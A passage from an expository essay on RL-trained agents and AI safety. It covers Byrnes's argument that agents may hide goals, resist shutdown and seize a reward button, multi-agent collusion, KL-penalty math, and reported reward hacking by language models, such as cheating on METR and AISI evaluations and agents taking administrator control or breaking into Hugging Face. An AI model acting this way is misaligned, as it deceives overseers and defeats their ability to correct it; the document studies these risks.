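RL researchers already cope with such problems by watching what the agent does, switching it off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and to keep producing profitable products, for quite a while. It stops working when the agent can plan around the programmer. An agent that foresees a shutdown can prepare for it, for instance by hiding its goals until nobody can stop it.

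Byrnes thinks the apparent decency of most people and most chatbots is a poor reason to doubt that an agent would want such things. Most people have innate social drives, so when they see someone they admire following a norm, they feel some pull to follow it too. An agent without those drives would learn only what happens to those who follow the norm. Language models get their decency from pretraining, which turns what people wrote directly into what the model writes. An agent that learns from its own rewards would have neither the social drives nor the pretraining.

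On this view, adjusting the reward can't make the plan safe. If a hundred adjustable coefficients define the possible rewards, and every setting would make a powerful agent dangerous, then the outer level has no safe option to choose from what Byrnes calls "a 100-dimensional snake pit".

The neural network that computes the reward adds another difficulty. Byrnes (2026), in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, points out that inputs which maximise a trained network's output tend to be bizarre, because the search leaves the region where the network learned anything sensible. Developers could penalise unfamiliar behaviour, much as the KL penalty does for language models. But these agents are meant to find ideas that people haven't had, and Byrnes expects developers to keep weakening the penalty until the agents find them.

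This argument is based on how the algorithms work and supported by many small examples of agents exploiting badly written rewards, but nobody has tested it on an agent of the kind it describes. While an agent is still weak enough for people to correct, users can move its reward away from settings that cause trouble, through Silver and Sutton's outer level. Byrnes must therefore also claim that agents will become able to resist correction before anyone finds a reward that is safe without correction. That seems plausible, given that nobody has such a reward today, but it's a forecast about how fast two kinds of research will progress.

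People are a partial counterexample. Byrnes thinks the human brain also chooses its actions by reinforcement learning and planning, yet people are often kind. Byrnes takes this as a sign that a suitable reward function probably exists, and has spent years trying to work out how the brain's reward function produces compassion, but has not yet found an answer.

Byrnes's objection concerns future systems that get all or nearly all of their behaviour from RL. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* excludes language models because they choose their actions mainly by imitation. In 2025 Byrnes was willing to take the apparent niceness of Google's Gemini more or less at face value. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes predicts that RL will dilute the niceness that language models got from imitation, but says it's unclear how fast.

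### Can a cheating agent be useful?

A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 post offered a more hopeful possibility, that developers would have to solve a large part of the alignment problem to get a useful product. AlphaZero became superhuman partly because nobody can cheat at Go, where the rules settle who won, but most valuable work has no such rules. If a company set a million AI researchers to automate AI research, and RL taught them to write papers that look good but are wrong, progress would stall until somebody found a real fix for the cheating.

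Byrnes replied that a reward button could be enough for a company. A person gives the agent a project, such as earning a billion dollars, and presses the button only after the money has been in the bank for a while and someone has checked how the agent got it. The person doesn't need to understand the work, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. Rewards would be rare, but an agent capable enough to worry about would have to be able to learn from rare rewards anyway.

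The button would be enough to make money, but Byrnes doesn't think it would make the agent safe. The agent would want the button pressed and would cooperate until it could seize the button. The button also wouldn't work for alignment research. People have disagreed for years about which arguments in that field are correct, so the agent would learn to produce whatever persuades the person at the button.

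The commenter thought that checking research is usually much easier than doing it, and that keeping a person in the loop would destroy most of the value of automation. The billion-dollar example answers the second point fairly well, since the person is involved only at the end. It works less well for projects whose failures take years to appear, such as a new building material or a change to a school curriculum. Policy-gradient training would then have to wait years for a single reward covering the whole project.

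Another commenter expected ordinary fixes to work in every case that developers test but fail somewhere beyond them. The danger would then depend on how capable AI is when the fixes fail. A failure before AI can automate AI research would force companies to invest in alignment, and one long after that would give AI systems time to help with the problem first. Failure would be dangerous in between, when AI can speed up AI research but can't yet do reliable alignment research.

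The early record of language models fits Byrnes's account. In the same discussion, in 2025, Byrnes called o3's dishonesty a minor problem that companies would soon correct without new ideas, and newer models did better on Anthropic's audits later that year. Optimists can also cite that improvement, so it doesn't help decide between the two sides, which disagree about what happens once an agent can anticipate the corrections.

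### Silver's and Sutton's companies

Silver and Sutton have both since started companies to pursue the forecast. Silver left DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that this was Europe's largest seed investment ever. Three of the six cofounders who joined that year had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, led reinforcement learning for AlphaStar and will lead it at Ineffable.

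The company's plan goes further than the 2025 chapter, which allowed for some human data. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by one of the company's investors, Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that would discover all knowledge from its own experience, without pretraining or imitation. The AlphaStar veterans have seen how hard that can be, since their agent played badly when it trained without human data. AlphaZero is the encouraging precedent, but it played board games, which have exact rules and produce a quick, certain result.

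Sutton cofounded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student. They want to build agents that never stop learning, because they think the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator and an agent's picture of it will always need updating. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He is less worried than Silver about where this leads. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked why people already feel threatened by AIs that don't exist yet. Byrnes answered that the 2025 chapter contains confident claims about the abilities of those same future AIs, and that people can reason about their motives in the same way.

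Neither company has shown that the forecast is right, and the leading systems of 2026 are still trained first on human text. But well-funded teams are now trying to build the kind of agent that Byrnes describes, so safety research on agents without a human prior is useful even if language models never resemble those agents.

### Several agents at once

Some people expect laws and markets to restrain even a callous AI, because cooperation benefits it. Byrnes replies that cooperating with people benefits the AI only while they have something to offer or some power to punish. AI systems could cooperate closely with each other, through contracts or because many are copies of one system, and still exclude people. This argument concerns relations between agents and doesn't depend on whether any of them cheated in training.

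The multi-agent argument can hold even when agents do exactly what their owners want. Suppose two companies' agents use the same database, and each can send requests at a moderate or a heavy rate. The first number in each cell is the value to company A, and the second is the value to company B.

| | B moderate | B heavy |
|---|---|---|
| **A moderate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A heavy** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

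A's agent gets one more unit for its owner by choosing the heavy rate, whatever B's agent does. B's agent faces the same choice, so both choose the heavy rate, and each company gets 1 when it could have had 3. This is a social dilemma, and making the agents more faithful to their owners or better at understanding instructions doesn't remove it. An agent that had picked up human habits of fairness or reciprocity might behave differently, so pretraining could still matter here through what it teaches agents about dealing with others.

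*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts such problems by the agents' incentives. In miscoordination, agents want the same thing but fail to achieve it, as when two drivers who both want to avoid a crash follow different rules of the road. In conflict, agents have different goals and fail to cooperate where cooperation would have helped. In collusion, agents cooperate in a way that harms others, as when sellers' agents keep prices high. Preventing collusion by stopping agents from cooperating may therefore make conflict more likely.

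They also list seven conditions that make these failures more likely, several of which multi-agent RL researchers had known for years. Agents that adapt to each other can set off feedback loops, so each faces a moving target, as every agent does in self-play. Agents may be unable to make credible promises. Developers and users may unintentionally select for bad behaviour by keeping the agents that bargain hardest and dropping the rest. Other risks relate more to large networks, where a small change to some agents can alter the behaviour of the whole, or a group can acquire abilities or goals that no member has.

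Researchers in multi-agent systems complain that builders of language-model teams are ignoring existing research. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, a NeurIPS 2025 position paper by La Malfa and colleagues, argues that many so-called multi-agent systems built from language models have little of the autonomy, social interaction or structured environment that the term implies. One co-author, Michael Wooldridge, has studied multi-agent systems for decades. The paper finds similar gaps in how the agents communicate and in how researchers measure the behaviour that emerges from a group, and warns that language-model researchers may waste time on problems that others have already addressed.

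This criticism also limits how far the old results apply today. If one company runs copies of a single model, and a lead agent directs all their work, the copies may have no separate interests that could conflict. Game theory is more useful when the agents have different owners or when training rewards them separately.

Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, take the argument furthest. They think general intelligence might first appear in a network of narrower agents that trade skills and services, rather than in a single system. Tests of each agent alone could then miss the most capable system in existence. They propose that agents trade in controlled markets, with limited connections to the outside economy, records that auditors can inspect, and reputations that agents can lose. The proposal shares a weakness with many economic regulations. Someone must have the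 power to keep agents and their owners inside the market, and an owner may profit by leaving.

### Where the two cases part

The case from pretraining and the case from growing RL give different answers to five questions on which there is now some evidence:

1. How much does reinforcement learning change a pretrained model? If it mainly selects among behaviours learned from people, the human prior remains a good guide. If it builds new ones, game agents become a better guide.
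2. Do language models exploit their rewards as game agents did, or does understanding what the designers meant hold them back?
3. When several agents learn at once in a social dilemma, do they end up defecting against each other, and does a start in human text change the result?
4. Does training against copies and rivals give language models the same strengths and blind spots that it gave the agents in StarCraft and Dota?
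5. Do agents that learn or work together develop signals and forms of collusion that nobody planned, and does the use of human language make these easier to catch?

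## How much reinforcement learning shapes a pretrained model

For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a short calculation shows how much the starting model limits the result. The limit is weaker than we would expect if RL only selected among things a language model already does. If RL did only that, studying the model beforehand should give a fair idea of what it could become.

### How far a KL penalty holds

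The penalised objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. For a single prompt, one can move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

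The values in the last denominator don't generally add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities. Dividing them by their sum, $Z$, gives a proper policy:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of steps. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) treats the reference policy as a prior belief and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence that updates it. The formula is the same whether $r$ is based on human preferences or is a verifiable reward (*Unifying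 ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, 2026).

Suppose a model shows some behaviour in one response out of a million, and those responses receive a reward 1 higher than the rest. The best policy multiplies the odds of the behaviour by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000, and the behaviour reaches 2.2 per cent of responses. With $\beta = 0.05$ the factor is about 485 million, and the behaviour reaches 99.8 per cent.

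The change is so abrupt because a policy that always shows the behaviour incurs a penalty of $\beta \ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, or about $13.8\beta$. This penalty is 1.38 at $\beta = 0.1$, which is more than the reward the policy gains, but only 0.69 at $\beta = 0.05$, which is less. The prior therefore protects against the behaviour only when the reward is small enough relative to $\beta$. Doubling the reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$, and developers who drop the penalty remove this protection.

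The formula describes the endpoint of ideal training, and real runs may stop well short of it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a chosen distance from its starting point. In experiments it cites, the penalty let models earn more training reward at the same distance, but did not give the designers more of what they wanted.

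The formula also leaves out exploration. A policy gradient can only reinforce responses that the model produces. With GRPO, if every attempt at a problem fails, the group's average is zero, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. The rarity of an unwanted behaviour is therefore much better protection against reinforcing it in a small experiment than in a frontier run. A run of 100,000 attempts has less than a 10 per cent chance of producing a one-in-a-million behaviour. But the AI company Reflection ran more than 100 million attempts over four weeks to train its Beam model, according to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026). If the behaviour were possible on every task, a run of that size would produce it about a hundred times even before any reinforcement.

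### What human data did for AlphaStar

AlphaStar is the best precedent among game agents because DeepMind removed the human data and then added it back in stages. Reinforcement learning improved little on imitation learning until a KL penalty kept the agent close to human play.

DeepMind measured the agents with Elo ratings, so the gaps translate into expected win rates. RL without the penalty added 84 points over imitation, enough to beat the imitation agent in about 62 per cent of games. Including the penalty added another 380 points, enough to beat the agent trained without it in about 90 per cent. The agent with no human data was rated 149, below the game's built-in "very easy" bot at 418.

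Vinyals and colleagues stopped the RL runs in this comparison at 10 billion steps, so the results measure how much human data helps within that limit. An agent starting from random weights might still learn StarCraft with more training, since OpenAI Five learned a comparably complicated game from random weights.

The penalty also didn't keep AlphaStar at the human level. On the public ladder, which uses a different rating scale, the imitation-trained agents averaged 3,699, while the final agents reached between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on the race they played.

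AlphaStar's interface gave it some abilities that people lack, such as selecting any set of units anywhere on the map. Vinyals and colleagues write that the agent didn't seem to exploit these abilities, which they attribute to the human prior. Their evidence is a professional player's assessment. If they are right, the prior kept the agent from adopting an unwanted strategy while it became much stronger. Developers hope for the same safety benefit in language models.

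### Sharpening or extending

Researchers test whether RL gives a language model new abilities by letting the base model and the trained model attempt each problem many times. They compare *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The base model should catch up as $k$ grows if RL only makes the model more reliable, which is often called *sharpening*, but the trained model should stay ahead if RL adds abilities.

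Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using several model families and RL algorithms. The trained models solved more problems when $k$, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models solved more when it was large. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's answers, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

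Training can improve a model's success rate on a single attempt but make it worse at large $k$. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 50 per cent of attempts and another in 2 per cent, and RL changes these rates to 95 per cent and 0.1 per cent. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 26 to about 48 per cent. With 64 attempts, both models will almost certainly solve the first problem, but the chance of solving the second falls from 73 per cent with the base model to 6 per cent with the trained one.

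*What Broke & Why* reports the same crossing in an experiment that cost about three dollars. After 200 steps of RL on mathematics, the open model Qwen3-14B improved by 2.1 percentage points with one attempt per problem and by about 4.8 points with four to sixteen. With 64 attempts, the base model solved more problems than the trained one. The handbook calls this result decisive, which is too strong for a short run that barely improved the model.

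*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolated 29 school mathematics problems that the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, but got right after RL. When the base model instead sampled its answers at random from its own probabilities, it was right 23.5 per cent of the time on a single attempt, and solved 78 per cent of the problems within eight attempts and all 29 within 64. RL had mostly taken right answers that the base model already gave fairly often and made them its first choice.

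The same paper attributes most of the gain from short training to better formatting, and a modest further gain from longer training to better reasoning. It also identifies a set of internal features that the model relies on for arithmetic. Disabling them substantially reduced the model's accuracy, but adding them to the base model reproduced only a small part of RL's gain. So even when the base model can already reach an answer, RL may change how reliably the model completes a computation in ways that adding a few features doesn't reproduce.

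Some of the gain may not need a reward at all. In an experiment by Karan and Du, which *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes, the researchers raised the base model's probability for each answer to a power $\alpha$ and rescaled. With $\alpha = 4$, for example, two answers with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent would move to about 84 and 16. Sampling this way came close to the results of GRPO on a standard mathematics test, with no training. Since

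$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{(\alpha-1)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

this is the KL optimum with the model's own log-probability as the reward and $\beta = 1/(\alpha-1)$. On that test, then, a model could gain about as much from trusting its own first guesses as from learning which answers were correct.

### The replies

Large-$k$ tests can overstate the base model's ability, because a program that checks only the final answer gives credit for lucky guesses. These tests also mostly use small models and short runs. *What Outcome RL Buys: Finishing, Reliability, Rarely Reach* (2026) mainly supports the sharpening view, but it also cites contrary work, including the ProRL paper, which concludes that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve.

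The strongest claim that RL can teach a model things it couldn't do before comes from *KARL* (2026). Its evidence is from three rounds of RL on an agent that looks things up over many steps, built on the open model GLM 4.5 Air. After training, the agent's score in one attempt matched the base model's best score in eight, and its best score in two attempts beat the base model's best in sixteen.

Sixteen attempts are too few to show that. A problem that the base model solves 2 per cent of the time has a 72 per cent chance of remaining unsolved after sixteen attempts. In the Qwen3-14B experiment, the trained model was ahead of the base model at sixteen attempts but behind it at 64. KARL's margin is much larger, though, and an agent that needs an eighth as many attempts is a different product, whatever the change is called.

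*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) proposes a strict definition, under which RL expands an agent's abilities if the agent can now solve some problem that the base agent could never solve, even with unlimited attempts under the same step limit. But a language model normally gives every token a probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce any answer short enough to fit. For problems that only need a written answer, nothing would count as expansion. In practice, the argument is about how rare a solution must be for the base model before it counts as new.

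Long tasks make it even harder to separate abilities that RL adds from those the base model already had. If a plan has twenty steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole plan about once in a million attempts. If RL raises each step to 99 per cent, the model completes the plan 82 per cent of the time. For practical purposes, RL has added the ability to complete the plan, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time.

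RL would struggle to find that plan if the reward came only at the end. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) responds to Yue and colleagues by using a curriculum, a chosen order for the training problems. In the twenty-step example, a developer could first train the model on the opening ten steps, which the base model completes about once in 1,000 attempts. After the model learns to complete those reliably, it succeeds at the full plan about once in 1,100 attempts, which gives RL successes to reinforce. OpenAI's shaped rewards for gold and buildings served a similar purpose in Dota 2.

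The sharpening results are therefore less reassuring than they seem. They suggest that a developer could learn what RL might bring out by sampling the base model first. But someone who reads 1,000 samples has only a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour, and could not recognise a dangerous plan from its ordinary first steps.

### Starting without a supervised stage

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a base model, with no supervised fine-tuning in between. This resembles how OpenAI Five was trained, except that the base model had already gone through pretraining. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* cites studies that found backtracking and self-checking in base models before any RL. R1-Zero shows that RL can make long reasoning common without human demonstrations of it at that stage, but it can't show that RL created the behavior.

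In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) describes a *mid-training* stage that mixes high-quality web text with worked examples of reasoning, and doubts that a true base model with minimal reasoning ability still exists, even inside the labs. So when a 2026 experiment finds that a base model could already solve a problem, the model may have learned to do so from those examples rather than from ordinary human writing.

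DeepSeek used R1-Zero to seed the reasoning of the full R1 model. In this way, behaviour that RL makes common in one model can become part of the next model's prior. Under the KL formula, one round of training at $\beta = 0.1$ raises the one-in-a-million behaviour to 2.2 per cent. If the developer makes that trained policy the new reference and repeats the process, the best policy shows the behaviour 99.8 per cent of the time, exactly as in a single round at $\beta = 0.05$. Each round keeps the policy close to that round's reference, but the policy moves further from the human starting point.

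### What the companies' own figures show

The academic tests mostly use small open models. OpenAI and Anthropic have now published figures that roughly show RL's effect on much larger ones. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on RL. Models with the same loss but different abilities must therefore differ in something that happened after pretraining.

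The table lists the losses and Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. The two companies' losses aren't comparable.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
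| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. These comparisons show that RL greatly affects what a model can do. They can't show whether RL sharpens existing abilities or adds new ones, because a model that became much more reliable would also score higher on benchmarks.

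Pretraining also still matters. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Kaplan's article gives some early evidence that a stronger prior helps alignment. Four Claude models went into post-training as one batch, and the larger ones behaved better in automated audits. On a scale where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may explain some of its good behaviour.

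RL's share of the computing used in training has grown very quickly. Lambert compares the computing used in the two stages for three models, measured in hours on a single graphics processor (GPU).

| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | RL, GPU-hours | RL relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Reflection's Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 times |
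| Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 times (estimate) |

The Inkling figure depends on Lambert's guess at how many processors the pretraining used. RL also spends much of its time generating attempts, which uses the processors less fully, so its share of the arithmetic is smaller than its share of the processor hours. Lambert also reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their combined computing. In that estimate, pretraining falls from 67 to 7 per cent of the total between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, while RL and other post-training rise from 5 to 55 per cent. The figures for the later quarters are outside projections, but the trend fits what the smaller companies disclose.

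More RL training still seems to improve models. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports sustained, log-linear improvement from RL, meaning that performance rises by about the same amount each time the training effort is multiplied by the same factor. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) credits that model's gains to both more efficient pretraining and "a large, unified RL run".

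RL can use a large share of a model's training compute without changing its behaviour much. If Oxford AIGI is right that RL provides about a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining, even an RL run with four times the compute of pretraining provides only four millionths as much information. But making a one-in-a-million behaviour the default takes only about 20 bits, so RL can change what a model usually does while leaving nearly everything it knows untouched.

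### Measurements that would settle it

The most useful test would compare a frontier model before and after its full RL run on long agent tasks, with thousands of attempts per task and a check on the reasoning as well as the answer. For solutions too rare to sample, researchers can compute the probability that the base model assigns to each token of the trained model's answer. If every token was already fairly likely, that would suggest sharpening, meaning that RL made existing behavior more probable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* also works at the token level. It intervenes on a base model to measure how much of the gain comes from the opening of an answer and how much from the rest. Its subtitle refers to "a few decisions the base model would not make".

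For safety, the useful measurement is how often a specific behaviour, such as lying about a test result, occurs in the base model and at regular points during training. A steady rise from one in a million would fit the KL formula. If a behaviour was absent from 100 million early samples and then became common, selection would be a poor explanation, unless the behaviour was a chain of familiar steps like the twenty-step plan. Companies could collect these counts from training runs they already do, and could also check whether RL makes good behaviours, such as cooperating with other agents, less common.

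Researchers could test the cause directly with an experiment like DeepMind's on AlphaStar. They would pretrain two models, removing examples of one behaviour from one model's data, and then give both the same RL. If both models then showed the behaviour equally often, the human prior would have made little difference to it. If only the model trained on unfiltered data showed it, developers could prevent some bad behaviour by filtering pretraining data. Using small models would make the experiment affordable, and repeating it with longer RL runs would show whether the prior's influence fades.

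## Reward hacking in games and in language-model training

Reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what its designers intended, is one of the oldest known faults of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not directly for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race, but the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, despite repeatedly catching fire, ramming other boats and going the wrong way.

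### When circling beats finishing

An example with invented numbers shows why the agent had no reason to finish. Suppose each target is worth 10 points, and the course has 20 targets and takes 80 seconds. A boat that completes the course earns 200 points. A boat circling in the lagoon hits three targets every ten seconds, which earns 3 points a second, so it passes 200 points after 67 seconds. If the game allows 120 seconds, it earns 360.

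A bonus for finishing would make it best for the boat to finish as late as possible, although the designers wanted a fast race. With a bonus of 200, racing from the start earns 400, which is more than circling the whole time. But circling for 40 seconds and then racing earns 120 + 200 + 200 = 520.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, like the points OpenAI Five earned for gold. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are *potential-based*, meaning that the designers give every situation $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$ and pay the agent only for changes in it. Without discounting, the payments over a whole game add up to

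$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl(\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If $\Phi$ measures how much of the course the boat has covered, a boat that circles back to where it started gains nothing.

Agents can exploit flaws in a simulator even when the reward matches the aim of the game. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI led by Bowen Baker trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. Seekers earned reward for seeing a hider, and hiders for staying out of sight. The hiders learned to build shelters, and the seekers learned to climb in over ramps. After the hiders began locking the ramps in place, the seekers exploited an error in the physics that let an agent move a box while standing on it. They rode boxes up to the shelters and got in. The hiders eventually learned to lock all the boxes first.

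### When the reward is right but the goal is wrong

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the reward and the simulator both work as intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. Its skill at dodging obstacles had carried over, but it had apparently learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

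Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which occurs when an agent still acts capably in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its reward specified. The score distinguishes it from reward hacking, in which an agent like the boat scores very well on a reward that doesn't express what its designers wanted. The CoinRun agent scored badly, even though its reward did express what its designers wanted.

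Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere. This fix is easy, but designers can only use it if they know which two goals the training fails to distinguish. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, and its training left open whether colour or shape mattered. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time.

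The same language model can have both faults. If flawed tasks reward cheating, the model may learn the goal of satisfying whatever scores it, and then pursue that goal on tasks without flaws.

### How often language models cheat

OpenAI's 2016 article suggested several remedies for the boat. The agent could imitate people, since nearly everyone would try to finish the race. A little human feedback might have stopped the circling. Experience with many games might give an agent a common-sense idea of what a race is for. Language models are now trained with some version of all of these, and they understand a written task far better than the boat understood racing, but they still engage in reward hacking.

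METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. On tasks that take people more than eight hours, the agent had cheated in at least 16 per cent of the runs that appeared to succeed, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The share of all attempts could be much lower. For example, if 100 attempts produced 21 honest successes and 4 successful cheats, the cheats would make up 16 per cent of successes but only 4 per cent of attempts. Cheating can be much more common on particular tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at one especially hard programming task.

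Cheating can make a model's abilities almost impossible to measure. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model succeeds at it half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted the cheats.

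| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the middle one runs from 13 to 11,400 hours.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, which required finding a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. The tasks allowed hacking within stated limits, and AISI counted any step outside those limits as cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI used another language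 model to look for cheating, so its counts are lower bounds. It found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and it thinks the details of training matter more.

### Whether training teaches the cheating

A finished model's cheating rate doesn't show where the cheating came from. People write about cheating often enough that the model could have learned it in pretraining. METR also notes that the wording of a task can change how often a model cheats.

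In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, and OpenAI later examined the training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that complex forms of cheating became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training reinforced them. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the testing tool, obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward.

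OpenAI's technical report on the incident also describes tasks with no legitimate solution. One agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent took administrator control of its machine, changed the time and collected the reward. OpenAI says that small faults are hard to avoid in training runs this large.

The policy gradient gives a reason to expect models to learn cheating most from impossible and very hard tasks. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times under GRPO and one attempt passes by cheating. If the other seven fail, the group's average reward is 0.125 and the cheat gets an advantage of 0.875, the only positive advantage in the group. If four of the others pass honestly, the average is 0.625, and the cheat and the four honest answers each get an advantage of 0.375.

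A cheat must also occur before training can reinforce it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to produce cheating with a deliberately insecure grader. Measured cheating rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and the researchers never got a high rate in any run they could afford. A flawed grader therefore doesn't automatically lead to cheating, although the much longer runs that companies can afford might produce more of it.

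Another way to look for the effects of RL is to compare finished models. He et al. (2025) compared models trained directly by RL, such as o1, with models that had been through preference training. They checked whether the models pursued *instrumental goals*, such as avoiding shutdown, which help with almost any other goal. The comparison can't isolate the effect of RL, because finished models differ in many other ways.

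Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided that problem by using saved copies (checkpoints) from a single RL run of OpenAI's o3. They wanted to know whether the model was pursuing the task or the grader's approval. The two goals normally lead to the same behaviour, as going right and getting the coin did in CoinRun.

Researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. At an early checkpoint, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 40 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the other copy.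 At a late checkpoint, the gap was wider, with figures of 87 and 9 per cent.

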